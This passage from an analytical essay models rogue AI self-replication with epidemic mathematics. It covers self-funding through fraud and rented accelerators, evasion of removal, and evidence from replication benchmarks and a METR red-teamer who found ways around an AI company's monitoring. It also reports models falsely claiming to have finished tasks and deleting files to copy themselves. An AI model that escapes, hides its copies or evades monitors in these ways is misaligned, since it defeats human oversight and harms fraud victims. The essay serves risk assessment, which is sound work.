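| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 |

A laboratory that tested only 16 copies would see nothing but decline, although a population of 1,000 copies of the same AI would grow.

Because these copies cooperate, the size of each escape matters. A group of 500 starts with an R of 1.01, but ten separate groups of 50 each start with an R of 0.68 and die out unless they find each other. If the copies were independent and R were above one, the chance of extinction would depend only on the total number of founders, so ten escapes of 50 copies would be as dangerous as one of 500.

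Small escapes can still add up if new copies join the ones already at large. With the same numbers, 20 escapes per generation would hold the population at about 80 copies. Thirty escapes per generation would eventually push it past 463 copies, and it would then keep growing even if the escapes stopped.

Crawley and Tanaka do not offer 463 as an estimate for any real system. As a check, they fitted their curve to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on the reasoning effort. With the other inputs unchanged, the minimum would then be between about 90 and 1,800 copies. Each fit uses three data points, and the benchmark does not test whether agents can add copies. Evidence from large groups would help, and OpenAI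 has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem.

The threshold also depends on how much each success adds. A gain of κN makes sense when a success is a discovery that every copy can use in parallel. If a success instead yields a fixed number of computers, larger populations gain less per copy. Growing from 16 to 100 copies, for example, raises the success rate only from 10 to 16 percent. In this case, R falls as the population grows, and there is no minimum size to pass.

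Coordination can also fail. In one variant, useful work levels off as the population grows because a shared channel or controller becomes a bottleneck. The minimum population needed for growth rises to about 550, and if β is below 0.026, no population of any size grows. In another variant, crowding makes very large groups less effective than medium ones, and the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 copies.

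### A few copies that do most of the copying

Suppose nine copies in ten start no others and the tenth starts twelve. The average, R, is 1.2, but if the population begins with a single copy, that copy has a 90 percent chance of starting no others. This could happen if most copies are on isolated machines and a few reach a data centre or an administrator's computer.

Epidemiologists measure such unevenness with the dispersion parameter, k. In the usual model, the negative binomial distribution, the number of new cases per case has mean R and variance R + R²/k. The smaller k is, the more the spread depends on a few cases. The chance q that a single founder's line dies out satisfies

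q = [1 + R(1 − q)/k]^(−k)

| Dispersion k | Extinction at R = 1.2 | Extinction at R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 69% | 20% |
| 1 | 83% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 89% |

When k is 1, the chance that one founder's line dies out is 1/R, as in the simple birth-and-death model. At R = 1.2, ten founders all fail 16 percent of the time if k is 1, but 72 percent of the time if k is 0.1. Uneven spread also explains why over 70 percent of the simulated Andes virus outbreaks died out at an R0 of 2.12. The negative binomial model would give that share with a k of about one-third.

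When k is lower, fewer lines survive, but the survivors grow much larger. At R = 2, a founder has an average of 32 descendants in the fifth generation, whatever k is. With k = 1, about half of all lines are still alive by then, and they average 63 copies each. With k = 0.1, only 12 percent are still alive, and they average 274 copies each.

Unevenness also makes R hard to measure from a small sample. In the example of nine in ten, an observer who followed 20 copies would have a 12 percent chance of seeing no reproduction at all, and would then put R at zero. Defenders can benefit from the same unevenness if they know which hosts lead to many others, because protecting those few would lower R more than protecting the same number at random. (A later section gives the dispersion measured in experiments.)

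### Losses that strike every copy at once

An average removal rate doesn't show that many copies could be removed at once because copies with the same weights, accounts or software share weaknesses. For example, a provider might close the one account that pays for all of them, or a security company might learn to recognise the software they all run.

Suppose every copy depends on one account, which the provider has a 20 percent chance of closing in each generation, and the population otherwise grows by half. The average growth factor, R, is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Starting from 100 copies, the average population after ten generations is 619. But the population has only an 11 percent chance of surviving that long, in which case it has about 5,770 copies, and it is certain to die out eventually. If copies were instead removed independently at the same R, a population starting from 100 copies would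 almost never die out.

The average can also mislead when shared losses are only partial. In one of Cadotte's examples, the population multiplies by 1.4 in a good generation and by 0.56 in a bad one, and 40 percent of generations are bad. The average factor is 1.064, which suggests growth. But three good generations and two bad ones multiply the population by 1.4³ × 0.56² = 0.86. If these factors applied for fifty generations, a few very lucky runs would raise the average population to 22 times its starting size, while the median would be less than a quarter of its starting size.

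The order of good and bad periods also matters. In another of his examples, a shock either doubles or halves reproduction in each generation, with equal probability, and the danger is that the population triples within two generations. The chance of that is 50 percent if the first shock persists and zero if good and bad generations alternate.

Crawley and Tanaka's model contains shared luck of this kind, because all copies succeed or fail together on each attempt. Suppose 10 percent of copies disappear per interval and a success adds 50 percent, which gives the 20 percent success threshold in their illustration. At 463 copies, where attempts succeed 20 percent of the time, the average population holds steady, but a typical one shrinks because it loses 10 percent four times for every gain of 40 percent. For the typical population to grow, attempts must succeed more than about 24 percent of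 the time, which takes roughly 1,900 copies.

Diversity protects a population against such shocks. Suppose the 100 copies in the first example form five groups, each with its own account, and each account has an independent 20 percent chance of closing each generation. The average growth factor is still 1.2. But if survivors can rebuild the groups that close, the population disappears only when all five accounts close in the same generation, which happens about once in 3,100 generations. Even without rebuilding, the chance that at least one group lasts ten generations is 43 percent, compared with 11 percent when all the copies share one account.

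If some copies are harder for defenders to remove than others, the average R also changes as the mix of copies changes. Take 990 ordinary copies with an R of 0.5 and 10 that defenders rarely detect, with an R of 1.2. After seven generations 44 copies remain, about four in five of them hard to detect, whereas the starting average of 0.507 would predict about nine. The population then grows, reaching over 380 by generation 20. Cadotte compares this with antibiotics that clear the susceptible bacteria and leave resistant strains to cause later infections. Crawley and Tanaka's model cannot show the effect, because it holds the mix of copies fixed as the population changes size.

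### A subcritical lineage that changes

The ten hard-to-detect copies were there from the start. A lineage can also produce such a variant on its way to extinction, as Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003), in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, showed for pathogens that jump from animals to people. In their model, each introduction has an R below one and starts a chain of infections that would normally die out. Each new infection has a small probability, μ, of carrying a mutant with an R above one. (This μ has nothing to do with Crawley and Tanaka's loss fraction.)

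A chain produces R/(1 − R) further infections on average, so it produces a mutant with probability of roughly μR/(1 − R) when μ is small. For an epidemic to follow, the mutant's own line must also survive, which happens 58 percent of the time if its R is 1.5 and new infections follow a Poisson distribution, as the model assumes. With μ at one in a thousand, the chance of an epidemic is as follows:

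| R of the original strain | Average further infections | Chance of an epidemic after 100 introductions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 41% |

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore matters a great deal, even though R alone predicts extinction in both cases. Antia and colleagues found that the chance of emergence depends most strongly on the original strain's R and only modestly on the mutant's. They warned that fading immunity from smallpox vaccination could make monkeypox more dangerous in this way, even if its R stayed below one. The live virus in the oral polio vaccine also has an R below one, by design, but *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* notes that it can evolve higher transmissibility.

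The lower the strain's R, the more it has to improve to cause an epidemic. *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* gives the required improvement as a factor of 1/R, which is 1.25 at R = 0.8 and 2 at R = 0.5. If the improvement takes several mutations, and none of them helps until the last, an epidemic is much less likely. At R = 0.8 and μ = 0.001, about one introduction in 430 leads to an epidemic if one mutation is needed, and about one in 108,000 if two are needed. The odds are better if each mutation helps a little, and worse if the first one does harm. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* extends such calculations to any number of successive mutations.

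For an AI lineage to cross the threshold in this way, a copy must make a change that raises R and pass it to its successors, and they must be able to pass it on again. Cadotte lists weights, code, instructions and persistent working state as what successors can inherit. A copy that finds a better way to earn money but sets up its successors from the original files doesn't pass the improvement on. Copying weights exactly creates no variation, so inherited changes are more likely to come through notes and changes to the harness, or through new training if the copy has the computing power for it.

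Random mutation may be a poor guide to how often such changes occur. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announcing a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", noted that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. An AI might make several changes at once where a virus would need several lucky mutations in a row. Copies could also share what they learn, so one discovery could raise the R of every lineage, and a lineage that dies out could leave notes for others. But a copy that defenders shut down may never learn how it was detected, so the survivors may not know which change would help.

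Biologists and philosophers disagree about how near uncontrolled AI evolution is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, accept that the self-replication seen in tests so far did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible and call for immediate regulation. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thinks they overstate how close it is. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will at first control AI reproduction by deciding which systems receive computing resources. That is reasonable for AI systems inside companies, but a rogue copy is by definition outside such control.

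Cadotte's test for evolution in a deployed population is whether inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. An experiment would have to follow several generations and compare lineages with different inherited traits, so showing that an AI can copy itself once is not enough.

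## Analyses of whether rogue AIs could pay for their own growth

Patching cannot stop a population that pays for its computers, so it matters whether rogue AIs could earn enough to grow. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a November 2024 METR post by Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, argues that they could and finds no decisive barrier to a large rogue population. Its central calculation concerns what a whole population could earn, whereas R depends on what each copy earns and how long it lasts.

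### From escape to a large population

The threat model starts with AI copies that nobody controls, for instance because somebody stole the weights or an AI escaped, and these copies then earn money. Clymer and colleagues gave the example of business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as a coworker or supplier to get a firm to send them money. They estimated that rogue AIs with 5 percent of that market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

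The copies spend this money on accelerators, the processors that run AI models. A rogue AI is not a legal person, which makes large purchases harder, but Clymer and colleagues thought it could probably pass basic identity checks by using shell companies. It could also buy gaming graphics cards, which they estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power for running AI models.

Finally, the copies spread over many hidden clusters of computers. After talking to experts, Clymer and colleagues concluded that AIs could probably hide most of these clusters by using known anonymity tools competently, so authorities would find it impractical to shut them all down.

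The post measures population in human-equivalents, meaning the number of people whose work the AIs could do. That unit is sensible for judging how much harm they could cause, but it doesn't work for R because a faster chip adds human-equivalents without adding a copy.

| Step | Input to the formula | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Number of founders (not part of R) | Assumption |
| Fraud | Income per copy | Crime statistics for the market's size; an assumed 5 percent share; no figure for income per copy |
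| Renting or buying accelerators | Running cost and set-up cost | Market prices; no figure for the money a new copy needs to get going |
| Passing identity checks | Set-up cost and delay | Judgement; no measured success rate |
| Hiding the clusters | Mean lifetime | Expert opinion; no removal rate |

The missing removal rate is the most serious gap. The argument about hidden clusters also concerns eradication, which would require defenders to find every cluster. Bringing R below one is easier, because defenders only have to remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves.

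Even so, R could be above one when defenders find most clusters quickly, because a few well-hidden clusters can greatly raise the mean lifetime. Suppose defenders find nine out of ten clusters after an average of ten days, while the tenth lasts a year. The mean lifetime is then 45.5 days, and the hidden cluster accounts for four-fifths of it.

### The calculation at 2026 prices

Americans reported losing almost $3.05 billion to business email compromise in 2025, according to CyberScoop, so a 5 percent share would be about $152 million. Reaching "hundreds of millions" requires including victims abroad or those who never report the crime. CyberScoop notes that the FBI's figures cover only what victims submit to it. The figures also measure victims' losses, which are larger than what criminals keep after banks freeze some transfers and middlemen take a cut, and nobody knows whether this error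 is larger than the one from missing victims.

Accelerators have become more expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the one-year contract price of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre accelerator, at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Without a long contract, rents ranged from about $2 to $12 an hour later in 2026, and *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a market median of $3.39. The next table shows how many H100s the copies could rent year-round at different incomes if they had no other expenses.

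| Annual income | At $2.35 an hour | At $3.39 an hour | At $12.29 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of business email compromise ($152 million) | 7,400 | 5,100 | 1,400 |
| 5% of investment fraud ($432 million) | 21,000 | 14,600 | 4,000 |
| 5% of all reported US cybercrime ($1.04 billion) | 50,700 | 35,200 | 9,700 |

The first row is closest to METR's example. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade tests used two processors per host. At that rate, 7,400 H100s would make about 3,700 hosts. If each host did the work of ten people, that would be 37,000 human-equivalents, but ten is a guess, and the total is proportional to it. Between October and March, the rise in contract rents alone cut the number of hosts that a given income can support by 28 percent.

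Rogue AIs that could pay for computing capacity might still have been unable to get it. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of accelerator, and that customers who had it were keeping it.

Rogue AIs could also buy the hardware. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists a single card at $25,000 to $35,000 without a server, so $152 million would buy roughly 4,300 to 6,100 cards a year. At $30,000, a card costs as much as 17 months' rent at $2.35 an hour, or 12 months' at $3.39, so buying pays off only if the cluster survives for a year or more. Owning the hardware removes the risk that a cloud provider will notice the customer and close the account, but the AIs would lose their whole investment if the police seized the cluster.

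### From total income to R

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers the cost of computing, tools, transactions and failed attempts. A copy that only breaks even can keep running but cannot pay for a second host. The paper has a separate condition for persistence, which is that new instances start faster than existing ones are taken down. Applied to each copy, this means that R exceeds one.

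To see how a fixed market limits growth, suppose a population of N hosts earns M dollars a day between them. Each host costs c a day to run and K to set up, and lasts L days on average. With purchases alone,

R = L × (M/N − c)/K

The reproduction number R equals one when the number of copies is N = M/(c + K/L), where M is the daily income the copies share, c is the daily cost of running one copy, K is the cost of setting one up, and L is a copy's lifetime in days. A 5 percent share of business email compromise would bring in about $417,000 a day (M), and renting two H100s at $2.35 an hour each costs $113 a day (c). The set-up cost K is unknown, and the $1,000 used here is a guess.

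| Mean lifetime | Income each host needs for R = 1 | Population at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | $123 a day | 3,400 |
| 30 days | $146 a day | 2,850 |
| 10 days | $213 a day | 1,960 |
| 3 days | $446 a day | 930 |

The market's size thus determines where growth would end, but whether growth begins depends on what one copy can earn before copies compete for the same money. If each host can make at most $200 a day and lasts 30 days, R starts at 2.6, the population doubles every 13 days, and a surviving line would typically need about five months to reach 2,085 hosts. By then it is earning the full 5 percent share, and further hosts only divide the same money. R falls to 1.6 at 2,500 hosts and to 1 at 2,850.

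The initial R depends heavily on rent. At $3.39 an hour, the same $200 host has an initial R of 1.1 instead of 2.6, and at $12.29 an hour it loses money from the first day.

The few published figures for what a single AI earns are low. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. One H100 costs $56 a day at the contract rate. In a test described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs. Four days is very little time to start a business, but a copy that defenders remove after a few days would have no longer.

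Fraud income would also be very uneven. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, enough to set up forty hosts at $1,000 each. A population that depended on such windfalls would have a small k, so most of its lines would die out early.

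### A simulation of servers that buy servers

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built software that rents its own servers. Each server distributes free videos, holds its own Bitcoin and checks every twelve hours whether it can afford to rent another server. The software follows fixed rules and contains no AI model. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace, with rent at €98 a month.

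In the first run, the founder had €10,000 and no server earned anything. The fleet grew from one server to 33 within 25 days, doubling every five days, and an observer at that point would have concluded that R was far above one. Replication then stopped, and the servers expired between day 49 and day 153. The 33 servers had 32 children in total, an average of 0.97 over their completed lifetimes. The growth came entirely from dividing the founder's savings among more servers. At the rent charged, €10,000 buys about 3,060 server-days, and 33 servers with a median life of 90 days use nearly all of them.

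An escaped AI with stolen money could produce the same pattern. We could infer little about R from its first few weeks, and would learn more from whether the population's total wealth, including prepaid rent, was rising.

In the second run, each server received income, and the fleet survived all 510 simulated days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. But Dogariu and Pouwelse had set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of all payments. They say this is well above what such a server could realistically earn. They also stopped all income whenever the fleet reached 60 servers and restarted it when the fleet fell to 40, to keep their computer from overloading. After its initial growth, the fleet moved between roughly 40 and 80 servers, as a population might in a market with no customers left.

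The servers also passed on a caution setting to their children, with small random changes. It determined how much money a parent kept in reserve. While income was coming in, the less cautious servers had about 50 percent more children per day. The cautious ones were expected to survive better when income stopped, but they died slightly faster. This was a single run, and no defender was looking for the servers. A real population that evolved to spend quickly would probably be easier to stop by cutting off its income.

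### Identity checks and the trail of payments

Qu and colleagues identify accounts tied to a verified person as a weak point for a self-funding agent, because closing the account stops the agent however much money it has. They point out that some services avoid this, since anyone who holds the cryptographic key to a wallet can spend from it, and some companies sell access to AI models, computing and storage for cryptocurrency. Dogariu and Pouwelse's design relies on a real marketplace that sells and renews servers entirely through Bitcoin and an automated interface.

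This shows that a program can rent an ordinary server without a bank account. The servers in that design cost €98 a month, though, while a pair of H100s costs over $3,000. To estimate R, we would need to know how many sellers of large accelerators would accept an anonymous customer, and how often a shell company would get past the sellers that check. The evidence doesn't establish either figure.

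If an AI can keep trying, identity checks raise its set-up cost. Suppose one application in four succeeds and each failure costs $200. The AI fails three times on average before it succeeds, which raises the set-up cost from $1,000 to $1,600 and cuts the paid part of R by 37.5 percent. That could bring an R of 1.3 below 1, but an R of 5 would stay well above it. Repeating the checks after the account opens would reduce R further, since it would also shorten the copy's life.

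Payments also leave traces, since Bitcoin transactions are public. Investigators who identify one rogue host can look for others that the same wallet pays for. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a wallet through the currency's protocol, and suggest that the law should provide other ways to freeze or seize an agent's funds. Exchanges and computing providers seem the most likely places to do this.

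A population can hide these links by giving each copy its own wallet, but then, as in the earlier worked example, a copy's savings may be lost with it. To avoid this, each of Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers sends its money to the richest other server two days before its lease runs out. This works when a lease expires on schedule, but a sudden shutdown would leave no time for the transfer. It also concentrates the fleet's money in one place, which Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge as a risk.

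A rogue AI's spending exposes it more than its income does. Human criminals also use traceable payments, yet reported US cybercrime losses rose by 26 percent in 2025 to $20.877 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). This is some evidence that traceability would not stop a rogue AI from earning money. But a human fraudster can take the money and lie low, while a rogue AI must keep paying for powerful processors in somebody else's data centre or keep them powered in a building of its own.

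### Competition for the same income

Rogue copies would have to compete in these markets with human criminals, who already have AI tools, bank accounts and accomplices. Americans reported losing $893 million to AI-enabled fraud in 2025, almost six times METR's figure for a 5 percent share of business email compromise, and there is no sign that any of that money went to AIs acting alone.

Competition may be harsher in lawful work. A company that runs AI agents can sell the same services as a rogue copy and rent the same chips. As long as an agent earns much more than its chips cost, companies will add agents, which lowers the price of the work and raises the rent on chips. If a company pays $2.35 an hour for chips on a long contract and a rogue copy pays $3.39 on demand, work that earns an amount in between keeps the company in business, but the copy loses money on it even before paying to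 stay hidden.

A defender of METR's argument can answer that rogue copies do not need much profit, because they have no wages or shareholders to pay and can put every dollar into growth. This helps them survive on a thin profit margin, but as the margin approaches zero, so does the part of R funded by profit.

Qu and colleagues give a better reply, which is that an agent has to be profitable only in some narrow field or for some of the time. Lawful companies will not compete with it in fraud, and a new kind of scam could pay very well before criminals copy it and victims learn to recognise it. That could lift R above one for a while. A niche is small by definition, though, so the population would soon fill it and need to find another. A few hundred copies could more plausibly support themselves this way than millions could.

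Cheaper computing helps a rogue copy less if every competitor can use it too, because the price of the work will also fall. This would apply to an AI system mentioned by Qu and colleagues that costs about a dollar an hour to run, under half the contract price of a single H100. A rogue copy would gain more from an advantage that others lack, such as stolen computers or a willingness to do what companies refuse to do.

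None of these objections is a decisive barrier in METR's sense. Together they make it doubtful that purchases alone could support a very large population, but R might still exceed one while the population is small.

### METR's later judgements

METR gave rogue replication a lower priority in 2024 despite finding no decisive barrier to it. That choice is defensible even if R is above one. Rogue copies would have to stay hidden and would have far less computing power than the leading companies, which would be running many more AI systems, some perhaps also misaligned, on much more sensitive work. A year later, however, METR named rogue replication as one of the two threats it had focused on, along with AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

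By August 2025, METR had begun to assess particular models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, it reported that METR had judged the model unlikely to be capable of rogue replication, "with some margin". METR relied mainly on GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 15 minutes, which means that the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a human expert about that long.

In November 2025 METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes. Extrapolating the trend under aggressive assumptions, it expected a horizon of at most about 13.5 hours by April 2026. METR considered this too short for an AI to acquire its own resources and defend them against fraud-prevention teams and the police, particularly since agents tend to do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks.

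That forecast covered six months, which have now passed. By spring 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, where the agents could easily check their own progress. The same agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A hidden population needs those skills to last, so the weakness mostly affects the removal rate and has less effect on how quickly an agent could obtain computers.

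METR tested this more directly in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

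METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile AI. He found ways around the monitoring and judged that an agent could set up enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. But he expected the company to catch it within a few days, or at most weeks, because an agent has to take many actions to achieve anything. 80,000 Hours also describes a test in which Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling 16 effective plans for evading the monitors from 16 ineffective ones.

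If we read "a few days, or at most weeks" as three days to three weeks, the removal rate is between about 5 and 33 percent a day. To reach an R of one, each copy would have to start a successor every three weeks at the lower rate and every three days at the higher one. Starting one may be easy for an agent that already has an employee's permissions. Keeping the copies running would be harder, because they would share logs, billing records and a network. Once investigators found one, they could look for the rest, so a company would probably remove all the copies together, and a second or third copy would do little to protect the population.

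These figures are one expert's judgement about one company, and they do not apply to the open internet. A rogue agent can get computers more easily inside a company than outside, because it pays no rent and can start jobs with an employee's access. Making a full copy of itself is harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights. An agent that only sends requests to the company's servers has not made a copy that could keep running elsewhere.

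Removal may also be slower on the internet than inside a company. A company owns its machines and can inspect or switch off all of them, whereas hosts on the internet may belong to many providers in different countries, none of which sees the whole population. Acquisition is likely to be slower on the internet too, because a copy would have to earn money to support itself and deal with strangers who check for fraud. R is the acquisition rate divided by the removal rate, so if both are lower, R could be higher or lower than inside a company, and METR's findings don't show which.

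Both rates also depend on what the copies try to do. METR found that agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that takes extra computing power for a short task and then stops has started a rogue deployment without trying to found a population. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its reassuring conclusions apply to the models of early 2026, not to those released since.

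## Tests of single replication steps and of a complete copy

METR had to rely mostly on an AI's performance on other kinds of work to judge how well it could set up copies of itself. Laboratories can also test replication directly. Some tests score each step separately, and others require the AI to produce a complete, working copy.

### Tests of single steps

*RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute released in April 2025, tests single steps of replication. It divides the abilities an AI would need to replicate across the internet into parts small enough to test, which gives 20 families of tasks in four domains. The agents worked in a sandbox, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible.

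| Domain | Example task | Results in April 2025 | Related part of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Weak against the more realistic defences | Number of founders (not part of R) |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check with a fabricated ID | Good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency; every model failed the identity check | Paid acquisition rate |
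| Replicating onto computers | Deploy copies across a network that can then do the same | Weak | Share of new machines that end up running a copy |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Weak | Removal rate |

The Institute tested seven frontier models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Each score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model can score 50 percent even if only 6.7 percent of its attempts succeed, assuming the attempts are independent. A rogue copy could probably make ten attempts at renting a server, but it might get only one attempt at a task that alerts a security team.

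Some of the low scores may reflect unwillingness. Models sometimes reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped ethically dubious parts. This is a problem because the Institute meant *RepliBench* mainly to show what models cannot do. The argument is that a model that cannot do all of the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, whereas one that can do them all might still fail to put them together.

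Another gap in the argument from inability is that failing a task rules out replication only if every way to replicate requires that task. An AI that fails an identity check may find a seller that does not require one, and an AI that cannot reach its own weights can install another model, as in the Palisade tests.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. Models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to get copies running and to keep access to the machines. The Institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

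In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier tests often left out persistence and the cost of computing. Their benchmark has five tasks. The easiest is to copy the agent's code within a folder, and the most advanced copying task is to move it into a neighbouring container, a sealed-off environment that works much like a separate computer. Eight models attempted all five tasks and passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Even the container task requires only that the code arrive, not that a model run there, and no task involves acquiring money or computers. In those respects the benchmark is further from testing a complete copy than some of the tests they criticised.

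The benchmark also reports an "R-score", a mark out of 100 that rewards speed, stealth and low use of resources as well as success. It is unrelated to the reproduction number. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but scored 7.58, largely because it was slow and went over its budget, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76.

### From step scores to a whole copy

Suppose that making a copy takes five independent steps and an AI succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time. With one try per step, it completes all five 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). With two tries per step, it succeeds at each step 96 percent of the time and completes all five 82 percent of the time. With three tries, it completes all five 96 percent of the time.

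Retries help this much only if failures are due to chance. An AI that does not know how to configure a piece of software will probably fail at it again. The steps may not be independent either. If the AI fails on the same fifth of machines at every step, it completes the whole sequence on the other 80 percent, but if it fails on a different fifth at each step, it never completes the sequence. Step scores of 80 percent are therefore compatible with any overall success rate from zero to 80 percent, even before retries.

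Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but make mistakes when they combine them.

Even with a correct success rate for the whole sequence, calculating R requires knowing how many attempts an AI gets in its lifetime. An AI that produces a copy in 33 percent of attempts has an R of 0.33 if it gets one attempt and 3.3 if it gets ten.

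### Copies on a machine the AI could already use

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that two open-weight models could create a live, separate copy of themselves without human help. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did so in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90 percent. OpenAI and Google had recently rated their own flagship models at the lowest risk level for self-replication, although those models were more capable than the two that succeeded.

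The same group at Fudan University in Shanghai followed this in March 2025 with a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. It tested 32 systems in ten trials each, and 11 systems made at least one complete copy. The agent ran in one container and had to request a second, move its weights and harness there, install missing software, and start both the model and the harness. The time limit was two hours for large models and 40 minutes for small ones. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model and Qwen2.5-32B each succeeded in seven of ten trials. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

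This task is arguably easy. Both containers were on the same physical server, and the prompt included the passkey for requesting the second one. System administrators routinely copy files to machines they already control. In terms of the formula, the researchers gave the agents a host and measured how often they managed to use it.

Even so, every rogue copy has to complete that step, and the agents had to work out how, because the researchers gave them no procedure and deliberately left some necessary packages off the software's list of requirements. In further trials, Qwen2.5-72B coped with targets that lacked basic tools, had their network ports in use or were short of disk space. It did this partly by shutting down other services and deleting existing files. On somebody else's server, these actions would be likely to attract attention, so a method that raises the success rate can also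 shorten the time a copy survives.

Systems whose models scored higher on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, tended to have higher success rates (correlation 0.69). This suggests that copying requires no specialized skill, and that models will get better at it even if nobody trains them for it.

### Breaking in and then copying

Unlike the Fudan studies, the tests by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research required the agent to break into another machine before setting up a complete copy there. The researchers built the targets, each a web application with one planted flaw of a common type, no defences, and login details for the underlying server stored where an intruder could find them. They named the target in the prompt and told the agent to break in and replicate, but the agent had to find the flaw on its own.

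The next table gives the results against one such target. The Claude and GPT models installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Qwen models copied themselves.

| Model | Working copies, excluding refusals | Success, excluding refusals | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
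| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

News reports mostly gave the figures that exclude refusals. Those figures are right for an AI that somebody releases on purpose, since that person can reword the prompt or train the refusals away. But if refusals persist in a rogue lineage, a copy that refuses makes no further copies, and the calculation of R should include that copy. Refusal rates were also erratic. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model refused in 62 percent of runs against this target, in none against the next and in 78 percent in a third set.

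The samples are also small. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 65 to 90 percent for its success rate. The interval for Qwen3.6-27B is 22 to 47 percent.

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. All three Claude models took full control of the target in at least 97 percent of the runs they did not refuse. Opus 4, released in May 2025, usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of 37 runs and started the server software in 26, but only 6 runs ended with a model that answered. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed all of these stages in most runs. The rise from 6 to 81 percent therefore came from better copying. The tests could not have detected any improvement in hacking, because the targets were already too easy for Opus 4.

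Qwen3.6-27B failed mainly at two stages, at about the same rate. It found the login details in 58 percent of runs, and 16 of the 27 copies whose weights reached the target ended up answering requests. Nearly all the other stages succeeded every time. Its average score over all eight recorded stages would be about 90 percent, although only a third of the runs produced a working copy.

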